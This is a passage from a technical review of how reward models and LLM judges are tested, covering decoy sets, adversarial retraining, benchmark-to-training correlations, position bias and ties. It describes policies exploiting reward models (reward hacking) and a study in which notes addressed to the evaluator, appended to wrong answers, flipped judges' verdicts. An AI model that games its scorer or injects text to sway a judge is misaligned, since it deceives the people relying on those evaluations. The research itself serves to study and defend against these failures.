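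Both patterns are plausible for reward models. A scorer that favours detail may keep rewarding longer responses after the extra length has started to make them worse. One that rewards correct formatting will stop distinguishing between responses once the policy always uses the correct format.

Decoys found by searching against one scorer also make comparisons with other scorers unfair, as in the test of eight energy functions where the function that had guided the simulation came last. For example, suppose scorers A and B are equally good. Each scores a response as its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, and the true answer is two points better than every decoy. Against a random decoy, both scorers rank the true answer first 92% of the time. If the tester instead uses the decoy that A scores highest out of 100, A's accuracy falls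 to 32% while B's stays at 92%.

To compare scorers A and B fairly, a tester can run an equally long search for decoys against each scorer, then test both scorers on both sets. A's result on the decoys found against A shows how A might behave in training, and it should be compared with B's result on the decoys found against B.

### Collecting the mistakes and refitting

The natural remedy is to add the search's mistakes to the decoy set, refit the scorer and search again. Schafer and colleagues call this self-consistent optimisation. Their energy is a weighted sum of terms,

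$$E = \sum_i \gamma_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ measures one kind of interaction in a structure and $\gamma_i$ is its strength. They start with cheap decoys, made by shuffling the amino acids of a known protein. For each interaction, they calculate how far the decoys' average differs from the native value (the vector $A$) and how the interactions vary together among the decoys (the matrix $B$). The strengths that maximise the energy gap divided by the spread of the decoys' energies are, up to a scale factor,

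$$\gamma = B^{-1}A$$

They then simulate the protein with these strengths, collect the misfolded shapes in which it gets stuck, and recalculate $A$, $B$ and $\gamma$. They repeat this until the strengths stop changing, usually after a few rounds. They can average the new strengths with the old ones to limit the change in each round.

Schafer and colleagues maximise a gap because no decoy set is complete. A function that puts the native structure just below every decoy in the set may fail on a new decoy. A wide gap relative to the spread gives some protection against decoys that nobody has generated, provided they resemble those in the set.

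### When no version of the scorer passes

The loop can also fail because the scorer is too simple for any setting of its adjustable numbers to rank the true answer above every wrong one. In *Protein folding using contact maps*, Vendruscolo and Domany studied energy functions that add up one number for each pair of amino acids in contact. There are 210 kinds of pair, so the function has 210 adjustable numbers.

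| Structure | Contacts of type X | Contacts of type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 2 | 2 |
| Decoy 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Decoy 2 | 1 | 3 |

Whatever energies the researcher chooses for X and Y, the native structure's total is the average of the two decoys' totals, so at least one decoy must do as well as the native structure or better. Refitting the energies can't change this, but a different kind of function could, such as one that also penalises the squared difference between the two counts.

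Vendruscolo and Domany looked for this kind of failure in crambin, a protein of 46 amino acids. They searched for low-energy patterns of contacts, adjusted the contact energies whenever a decoy had a lower energy than the native structure, and then searched again. After 11 rounds and 298,710 decoys, they proved that no set of contact energies could give crambin's native structure a lower energy than every decoy. The same kind of function had been able to reject all the decoys generated by threading.

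Refitting had still improved the failed function. At the start, nearly all the patterns that the search found had lower energy than the native one, and by the later rounds such patterns were hard to find. But those that remained were no closer to the native structure, averaging about 8 Å from it in every round.

Vendruscolo and Domany then added a term for how many contacts each type of amino acid prefers. The new function could reject all 298,710 decoys. They continued the search, and by round 15 the set had grown to 390,117 decoys, which the new function could not reject in full either. The same happened with six related antibody domains. A tester who had stopped at 298,710 decoys would have concluded that the extra term solved the problem.

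They also found a limit for threading decoys, when one set of contact energies had to work for many proteins at once. They could find groups of more than about 270 proteins for which no set of energies worked. That number depends on how contact is defined, however. In *On Design of Optimal Nonlinear Kernel Potential Function for Protein Folding*, Hu, Li and Liang (2003) reproduced an earlier result in which a simple sum of contact energies worked for 572 proteins, with contact defined by the distance between side-chain centres. Vendruscolo and Domany's crambin result uses only one definition, so it might also change with another.

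Hu and colleagues also built a more flexible function. It compares a structure's contact counts $c$ with those of stored native structures $N$ and stored decoys $D$:

$$H(c) = \sum_D \alpha_D K(c, c_D) - \sum_N \alpha_N K(c, c_N), \qquad K(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$K$ is close to one for similar structures and close to zero for different ones. A structure's energy is lowered by resembling a native structure and raised by resembling a decoy, and the weights $\alpha$ set how much each example counts. This function separated 440 native structures from 14 million threading decoys. It failed on 3 of 194 new proteins, while the earlier sum of contact energies failed on 7 and a standard statistical function failed on 85.

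These decoys were easier than the ones the functions failed on for crambin. Hu and colleagues call them "not very challenging", and those in one example had lost a quarter to a third of the native structure's contacts. The researchers refitted their function to the decoys it got wrong, but they took these from a fixed pool and did not search for new shapes that it might overrate. The result shows that a more flexible function can fit more examples, but not that it would rank the native structure above decoys found by such a search.

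Modern reward models are far more flexible than either function, so they can probably fit almost any finite set of decoys. But fitting more decoys doesn't give a scorer information it lacks. A scorer that cannot look up references may be unable to tell a real citation from a convincing fake, however many fakes the developer adds to its training data.

### Retraining reward models on their own mistakes

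In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers can run the same loop by collecting new human preferences on the trained policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, but so did the gains in performance.

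Adversarial retraining replaces some of that human work with an automatic search for the reward model's mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that leading reward models could give high scores to responses that human raters considered worse than ordinary ones. They added about 1,000 such responses to the training data as rejected answers, each paired with an ordinary response as the preferred one, and retrained the reward model from scratch.

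After two rounds, their search stopped succeeding, and further rounds helped little. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the trained policy worse, probably because the examples were too alike and the reward model overfitted to them. The procedure also used three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF. As the crambin experiments showed, a different search might still find exploits after one search fails.

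The retrained reward model scored 83.99% on the first version of RewardBench, an ordinary decoy test, compared with 83.29% for the original, even though policies trained with the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. It did slightly better on the difficult chat items and slightly worse on the ordinary ones. A developer comparing only the benchmark scores would have had almost no reason to prefer the retrained model.

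### Choosing pairs on which scorers disagree

A cheaper way to find a scorer's mistakes is to look for responses on which it disagrees with another scorer. When two scorers rank a pair in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong, unless the responses are equally good. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, built a test from such disputes. They rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then looked for the pairs of responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ with the largest value of

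$$\left|\,[s_A(a_1) - s_A(a_2)] - [s_B(a_1) - s_B(a_2)]\,\right|$$

Reward model A might score the two responses 0.9 and 0.3, while B scores them 0.4 and 0.6. A scores the first response 0.6 higher and B scores the second 0.2 higher, so their disagreement is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

Luo and colleagues collected five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used them to compare ten reward models. For each of the 45 pairings of models, they kept the ten response pairs on which the two models disagreed most, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked the better response in each pair. Its choices matched the majority of three human researchers in 94.5% of the 200 pairs checked.

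The ranking differed sharply from the one on *RewardBench 2*. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' table, came last. It matched the judge on only 24.9% of its disputes, while the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched on 91.6%. This fits Land and Bikel's finding that the V2 model matched unusually many wrong benchmark labels.

These percentages cover only the pairs on which two reward models disagree about which response is better. One model must match the judge and the other must not, so the average is close to 50% however good the models are. A result of 24.9% means that the model failed to match the judge in most of its disagreements with the nine other models. It could still be right on most ordinary pairs.

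The judge's preferences may also have affected the ranking. Luo and colleagues describe five disputes in detail, and in three they fault a reward model for preferring a short answer to a fuller one. If the judge tends to favour detail, reward models that prefer brevity will lose such disputes even when both answers are correct. Rescaling could introduce another bias. If a reward model gives one response an extreme score, rescaling squeezes its other scores together, so the largest disagreements will mostly be pairs that the other model scores far apart.

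The method needs few labels. Rankings based on five pairs of responses per pairing were very similar to those based on 100. They also stayed stable when the researchers repeated the test with different prompts, whereas rankings based on randomly chosen pairs varied much more. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of the disputed pairs raised its score on *RewardBench 2* from 56.8% to 59.9%. The model improved in maths and on questions with several right answers, but lost 5.4 points in the Focus domain.

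Choosing pairs that scorers rank differently isn't the same as optimising against a scorer, because the test can use only responses that language models have already written. A pool of 5,000 responses has about a 0.5% chance of containing an exploit that appears once in a million responses. A tester can add responses from policies trained against each scorer to find such exploits. But a tester can't use disagreement to find an error that all the scorers share, a weakness that Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge in their own search. Reward models built from the same language model or trained on the same preferences are especially likely to share errors, so a tester should choose scorers that differ in both.

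## Does a high decoy-test score predict good results in use?

A high decoy-test score is good evidence that a reward model will pick good responses from a batch, because that is nearly the same task as the test. It is much weaker evidence that training on the model's scores will produce a good policy. Training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores and on how well the reward model suits the policy, and a count of correct rankings doesn't measure either.

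### Picking the best of 16

Malik and colleagues compared test scores with selection results for 113 reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard test sets, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2* and the average quality of their picks had a correlation of 0.87, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

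A strong relationship is unsurprising because best-of-N sampling is also a ranking task. The reward model must pick the only right response out of four in the benchmark, and any right response out of 16 in best-of-16, where several may be right. The result is still informative because the benchmark's prompts don't overlap with the seven test sets.

Even with a correlation of 0.87, the reward model with the higher benchmark score may select worse when the two scores are close. If both measures follow a normal distribution and two reward models differ by half a standard deviation on the benchmark, the higher scorer will also select better about 73% of the time.

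The figure also depends on which model writes the responses. Malik and colleagues chose a weak model after trying stronger ones that answered too many questions correctly. If 95% of the responses are right, a random choice is right 95% of the time, so a perfect reward model can add at most five points. The results of different reward models are then so close that there is little difference for a benchmark to predict.

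Of the domains, factuality had the highest correlation with the overall result. The maths score was a good guide to selection on maths and programming questions, so it is the first score to check when selecting maths solutions. Focus and Ties had lower correlations, probably because none of the seven test sets measures those skills.

Tests that ask for the best of several responses may predict best-of-n selection better than tests on pairs. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of test from the same material and compared scores on them with best-of-5 results. The list tests generally had higher rank correlations with those results than the pair tests did, and the first RewardBench predicted them poorly. This is weak evidence for preferring lists, because the comparison used only reward models that output a single score, and the main leaderboard includes just eight of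 these. With eight models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tests, so the last two columns are not comparable.

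| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with swapped labels in the training data | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

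The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies differ by only 1.2. A comparable model trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, scored 60.3, and all nine policies did about as well.

The benchmark did identify the worst scorers. The reward model that scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from guessing, produced a policy 16 points worse than the starting model. The one that scored 21.9 left the policy almost unchanged, and the one that scored 42.0 improved it by about two points.

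The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave poor results when used for PPO training. They were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy was from the Tulu family, though both families descend from the same base model. The top scorer, at 72.9, was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16 selection, but the policy trained with it scored only 54.5, barely above the starting point. The best-of-16 responses came from the same model that PPO then trained, so an inability to rank that model's responses can't be the whole explanation.

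In one comparison, Malik and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the model family by training a Llama-based reward model and two Tulu-based ones on the same preferences with the same settings.

| Reward model built from | Benchmark score | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 59.1 | 60.3 |

The gap remained when the team repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The experiment doesn't show what causes the gap, and it covers only three mismatched reward models and one policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model family, instead of using that reward model directly.

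Using a different benchmark would not have solved the problem, because the Llama-based reward models also had the highest or nearly the highest scores on the first RewardBench, on *RM-Bench*, and on the correctness part of the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had earlier found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

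### Why similar outcomes limit the correlation

A benchmark cannot predict differences that are mostly chance. Suppose the true differences between policies have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the random variation between runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Even a benchmark that measured the true differences perfectly would have a correlation of only

$$r_{\max} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

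with the observed results. The nine similar policies have a total standard deviation of 0.39 points. If random variation accounts for 0.3 of this, $\tau$ is 0.25 and the highest possible correlation is about 0.64. (Variances add, but standard deviations don't.)

The random part may be even larger. The two Tulu-based reward models in the last table have the same listed recipe, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points, two-thirds of the full range among the nine. The correlation for the nine is −0.26, but with so few runs and such similar outcomes, this doesn't show that better scorers make worse policies.

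Malik and colleagues may narrow the range further by reporting the best intermediate version of each policy, so that a policy that improves and then collapses receives its peak score. This is reasonable for a developer who can test each version and stop in time, but it hides much of the overoptimisation that a poor reward model might cause.

A single extreme case can instead make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. The table gives correlations calculated from the published results.

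| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the lowest scorer | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| The nine well-matched ones | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Without the lowest-scoring reward model, the correlation for selection remains, but the correlation for training mostly disappears. A developer can use the benchmark to avoid a very bad reward model, but these runs give no reason to expect that a score of 68 will lead to a better policy than a score of 55.

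### Tests that predict better

Scores on several benchmarks have reportedly tracked the results of trained policies more closely. In an early example, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* found that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies.

RewardMATH changed both the source of the solutions and the number of decoys, so its success doesn't show which change mattered. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, separated them by comparing 16 test designs on 14 reward models. They first measured how much of the possible benefit each reward model lost in best-of-N sampling with up to 1,024 responses:

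$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ is the improvement from selecting responses by the true measure of quality, and $g$ is the improvement from selecting them by the reward model. The variable $x$ is the square root of the divergence from the original policy, which is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for $n$ responses, so $x$ increases with $n$. The measured range ends at $x = k$. A $\gamma$ of 0 means that selecting by the reward model works as well as selecting by the true measure, and a value near 1 means that it brings almost no benefit. With correctness as the true measure, the 14 reward models had $\gamma$ values from 0.42 to 0.99 on one of the two policies.

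Measuring $\gamma$ takes over 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so a test that predicts it with fewer would be useful. The last column of the table gives $r^2$, the squared correlation, for the same policy.

| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human | One, by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
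| Human | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.21 |

The first row shows the RewardBench design. Changing only one side helped a little, and changing both raised $r^2$ to 0.82. Going from one decoy to nine added much less. Three versions of the same mistake worked poorly compared with three separate mistakes. Fourteen reward models are enough to distinguish an $r^2$ of 0.03 from 0.82, but probably not 0.92 from 0.94.

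These values are high partly because Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ using best-of-N sampling on the same 500 maths problems that supply the test items. A test of ranking should predict such a measure well. Predicting the results of training is harder, and Kim and colleagues had training results for only ten reward models with one policy and nine with the other.

For the ten reward models, Kim and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same items, each with three correct and three wrong solutions. The share of correctly ordered pairs had an $r^2$ of 0.83 with the trained policy's accuracy. A stricter measure, which required every correct solution to outscore every wrong one, had an $r^2$ of 0.74, although it predicted $\gamma$ better. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a steady signal across many comparisons than on a perfect ranking. That is plausible, but ten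 reward models are too few to distinguish 0.83 from 0.74.

The ten trained policies were also very similar in accuracy, ranging from 26.0% to 30.2%, whereas best-of-64 accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% across all 14 reward models. On 500 problems, an accuracy of 28% has a standard error of about two points. Because the policies answered the same problems, the differences between them are estimated more precisely than that suggests, but changing a few answers could still change their ranking.

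Most of these ten reward models came from a different model family than the policy. The best policy was based on Mistral and trained with a reward model based on Qwen. A mismatch in family therefore doesn't always ruin training, at least in maths, where correct answers are easier to define than good conversation.

### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

A judge can pick the better response for a bad reason, such as its use of bullet points. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's reasons affected the policy trained with it. Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%) on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

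The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. RRM-32B gave inadequate reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. On three benchmarks, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the average results of trained policies. The correlations rose to 0.92–0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons also matched.

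The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the published HelpSteer3 results are fitted to only seven judges, including RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the correlations are 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure, and six judges are too small a sample to establish that the stricter measure is better.

A direct comparison better supports checking a judge's reasons. Lai and colleagues trained two judges from the same eight-billion-parameter model, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other only when its reasons were also sound. The judges had similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, 72.9% and 73.1%, but the policies trained with them averaged 57.6 and 59.7. With a pair of larger judges, the policies averaged 59.4 and 61.7. The second judge in each pair also learned from reference reasons written by another model, so its advantage may not come from sounder reasoning alone.

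### Matching the test to the use

A benchmark may also predict results in use better when it covers the same subject as the final task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a test that covers ten cultures in those cultures' own languages. They produced the decoys by giving language models reference material that didn't match the question.

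Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu model as Malik and colleagues, and tested the policies on cultural questions. The reward models' CARB scores correlated with the results with an $r^2$ above 0.6. For M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench, $r^2$ was below 0.1. This suggests that the subject of the test matters. A few very weak reward models could have raised the CARB figure, but they would probably have raised the M-RewardBench figure too. Zhang and colleagues also tested 20 reward models for selection and again found strong correlations for CARB and weak ones for M-RewardBench.

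Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did something similar for individual users in *Personalized RewardBench*. Each question has two responses of high general quality, but only one meets the user's criteria. They report that the benchmark's scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of earlier benchmarks. They also used personal criteria to grade the final responses, so the test and the outcome measure much the same thing. This helps developers of personal assistants, but it doesn't make the benchmark a better guide to other uses.

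Kim and colleagues also tested their design outside maths, on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. For code, the design predicted results better than RewardBench and *RM-Bench* did. For safety, its rank correlation with results was just over 0.6, but with only nine models, a correlation below about 0.70 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

### How many reward models are enough?

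The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from each correlation and the number of reward models. The two rows for maths tests use the ten PPO runs by Kim and colleagues.

| Test | Use | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2 | Training, all runs | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
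| RewardBench 2 | Training, well-matched runs | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Maths, RewardBench design | Training | 10 | 0.06 | −0.59 to 0.66 |
| Maths, three correct and three wrong, share of pairs | Training | 10 | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| CARB | Training | 17 | At least 0.77 | 0.47 to 0.91 |
| HelpSteer3, verdicts | Training | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3, verdicts and reasons | Training | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

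The CARB interval is for a correlation of exactly 0.77. All the intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that reward models are independent, but many share a base model or training data. They also assume that the data are roughly normal, and one extreme scorer can violate that assumption.

Only the first correlation is precise. Samples of seven to ten can be enough to detect a very strong relationship, but they are too small to show that a test with a correlation of 0.9 is better than one with 0.8. The evidence that test design matters is strongest where the same reward models give very different results under different designs, as with the two maths designs, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

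### Why the gaps between scores matter

Even a perfect ranking doesn't determine how a policy learns. Malik and colleagues cite a finding by Razin and colleagues (2025) that the results of training depend on both a reward model's accuracy and the variance of its scores across a policy's responses to a prompt.

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Scorer A gives correct answers 1 point and wrong answers 0. Scorer B gives them 0.1 and 0. Both scorers are 100% accurate and would pick the same response in best-of-N sampling.

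In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each training step changes the log-odds of the correct answer by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the current probability of the correct answer, $g$ is the gap between the two scores and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 1$, the first step adds 0.16 for Scorer A and 0.016 for Scorer B.

| Training steps | Correct answers, Scorer A | Correct answers, Scorer B |
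|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| 20 | 90% | 26% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% |

A less accurate scorer can therefore produce a better policy early in training. Suppose Scorer C also has a gap of one point but ranks the wrong answer first on 10% of questions. After 20 steps, its policy would be right about 82% of the time on average, compared with 26% for the policy trained on the perfectly accurate Scorer B. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, B's policy would eventually overtake C's, because C's can never be right more than 90% of the time.

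With the penalty, more training may not help. At β = 0.05, the ideal policy for Scorer B gives the correct answer only 65% of the time, while the ideal policy for Scorer A almost always gives it.

In this example, a developer could remove the difference by multiplying B's scores by ten. Real reward models are harder to correct because the gaps may be wide on some prompts and narrow on others. Some algorithms, including GRPO, rescale the scores separately for each prompt. That equalises A and B, but it also magnifies meaningless differences when all the responses to a prompt are equally good. With three or more responses per prompt, the relative sizes of the gaps still affect learning after rescaling.

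The spread also depends on the policy. A reward model might separate one model's good and bad responses more widely than another's, which could partly explain why the model family mattered in the PPO runs. A developer can check the spread before training by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy and comparing their scores. But a wide spread is useful only if the ranking is mostly right, and a response that exploits the reward model and gets an extreme score also widens the spread.

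Protein scientists need the same distinction between selecting from a list and guiding a search. An energy function that gave the native structure −1 and every other shape 0 would pass any decoy test, but it could not guide a search, which needs the energy to fall gradually as the shape improves. A function can also reject every decoy in a list and still lead a search to a wrong shape, as Vendruscolo and Domany's contact energies did with crambin.

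## How does the test change for judges and for tasks without one right answer?

A reward model usually scores each response alone, and its scores rarely tie. A judge often reads two or more responses together and gives a choice or a coarse grade, such as 4 out of 5. The order of the responses can then change the verdict, and ties are common, so the tester needs rules for handling both order and ties.

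### Running both orders

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 16 judges the same pairs of responses in both orders. For the median judge, swapping the order changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chat responses, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 8% and 25%.

Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts every time, but it favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. In an extreme case from *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge scored 58.1% on one benchmark by giving the same answer to every item.

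Testers can combine a judge's results from the two answer orders in several ways. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a 90% probability of being better when it comes first, but only 40% when it comes second.

| Rule | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Show one order, chosen at random | Passes half the time |
| Require the right verdict in both orders | Fails |
| Average the two probabilities | Passes, with 65% |

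Requiring the judge to be right in both orders also changes the chance level. A judge that always picks the first response gets 0%, and one that guesses at random each time gets 25%. With a single random order, both get 50%. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so testers usually shuffle the responses instead of running every order.

### How the rule for ties decides the result

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on texts averaging about 3,000 tokens. Most items have one true answer and three decoys. GPT-4o scored 60.9% when it chose the best text directly, but 41.1% when it graded each text separately. It often gave several texts the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie with the true answer as an error.

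A judge's grade contains less information than the model has. Before it writes a grade, a language model assigns a probability to every possible grade, and an ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another 55% and 45%. Both get a 5. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the average grade instead:

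$$\text{score} = \sum_{g} p(g)\, g$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of grade $g$. The two responses now score 4.60 and 4.55, so the tie is gone.

They tried this on two attempts by an AI agent to speed up a database query. Both new queries ran faster, but the agent checked its results against the original database in only one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the pair 100 times with each method. The last three columns show accuracy under different rules for ties.

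| Method | Right | Tied | Wrong | Tie = error | Tie = half | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 | 12% | 56% | 100% |
| Average grade, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Average grade, 1–20 | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% | 77% | 77% |

The ordinary judge is the worst of the three under one rule and perfect under another. The average grade breaks every tie, but some the wrong way, because the differences are small and vary from run to run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation.

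This example is a single pair chosen to show the effect. In a broader test on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the ordinary judge tied on 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues also used average grades to select one of GPT-5.5's five attempts at each task, which raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%. To limit order effects, they first arranged the attempts in a random ring and compared neighbours, so each attempt appeared once in each position.

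Ties can also change which judge comes first on a leaderboard. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues report an accuracy of 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The order reverses on Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement with the labels and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini's kappa is 0.841 and Claude's is 0.875. With two equally common labels and no ties, Gemini's accuracy would give a kappa of 0.93. The most likely explanation is that kappa includes ties and the accuracy figure leaves them out. If so, Gemini tied on about 5% of pairs and Claude on about 2%. Counting those ties as errors would make their accuracies roughly 92% and 94%.

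### LLMBar, JudgeBench and VerifyBench

LLMBar, from 2023, contains 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In many of them, the wrong response has more surface appeal, such as a more engaging tone. JudgeBench, from 2024, tests correctness on hard questions, including maths and programming problems, and the same language model wrote both responses in each of its pairs.

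In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested recent models on both benchmarks, using both orders. The models included decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text.

| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% |
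| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1% | 74.2% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 66.6% | 71.8% |

Reasoning added almost nine points to GPT-5.6's accuracy on JudgeBench but less than two on LLMBar. To judge a hard maths answer, a model usually has to work out the solution itself, but reading a response is often enough to check whether it follows an instruction. The top two scores on JudgeBench are too close to rank, since the 95% confidence interval on 350 pairs is about ±2.3 points at this level of accuracy. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 66.7% in the tests by Norman and colleagues, though scores from the two papers are not strictly comparable because the prompts and the treatment of ties differ. LLMBar scores also depend on which items the tester includes. *VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues, 2026), for example, averages only LLMBar's four adversarial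 subsets.

A good score on these benchmarks doesn't show that a judge is hard to manipulate. Subramanian ended each wrong response with a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 49% of the correct verdicts from Mercury-Decide, a decision model that scored 79.7% on JudgeBench, but only 4.7% of those from pplx-decider, which scored 81.1%. A policy could learn to write such notes on its own during training, so they belong in a judge's decoy set.

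In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the judge instead sees one response and a reference answer, and must say whether the response is correct. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. It excludes proofs and open-ended prompts. A harder version contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two.

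The published scores are for 2025 models and are out of date. Qwen3-32B got 95.8% on the standard version, and GPT-4o did best on the hard version with 72.6%. That was only 1.7 points better than rejecting every response, because 709 of the 1,000 hard responses are wrong. Researchers still use both versions, for example in *AutoVerifier* (2026).

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is a newer test of the same skill. Ten reasoning models compared answers to 600 expert-level exam questions with the verified answers, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. However, that average includes 429 items on which all 60 judge set-ups agreed. None could get those wrong, because the majority verdict became the label whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed. On the other 171 items, average accuracy was about 88%. Judges with similar accuracy also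 made different kinds of mistakes. The share of errors that came from accepting wrong answers differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. This matters in training because the policy gets rewarded for every wrong answer the judge accepts.

A reference answer changes the judge's task from solving the problem to matching an answer. When GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each JudgeBench question, Kev-4B's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.0%, and 11 of the 14 decision models that Subramanian tested scored between 90% and 94%. These scores are close to GPT-5.6's own 93.1%, probably because the judges inherit its mistakes along with its correct answers. On *RewardBench 2*, however, the reference lowered the scores of the four best decision models, including d1-ultra's, from 86.7% to 79.1%. Many prompts there test safety or instruction following, where matching a short final answer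 helps little. Testers should therefore report results with and without a reference separately. A judge that does well only with a reference may be unable to assess a response to a new question.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

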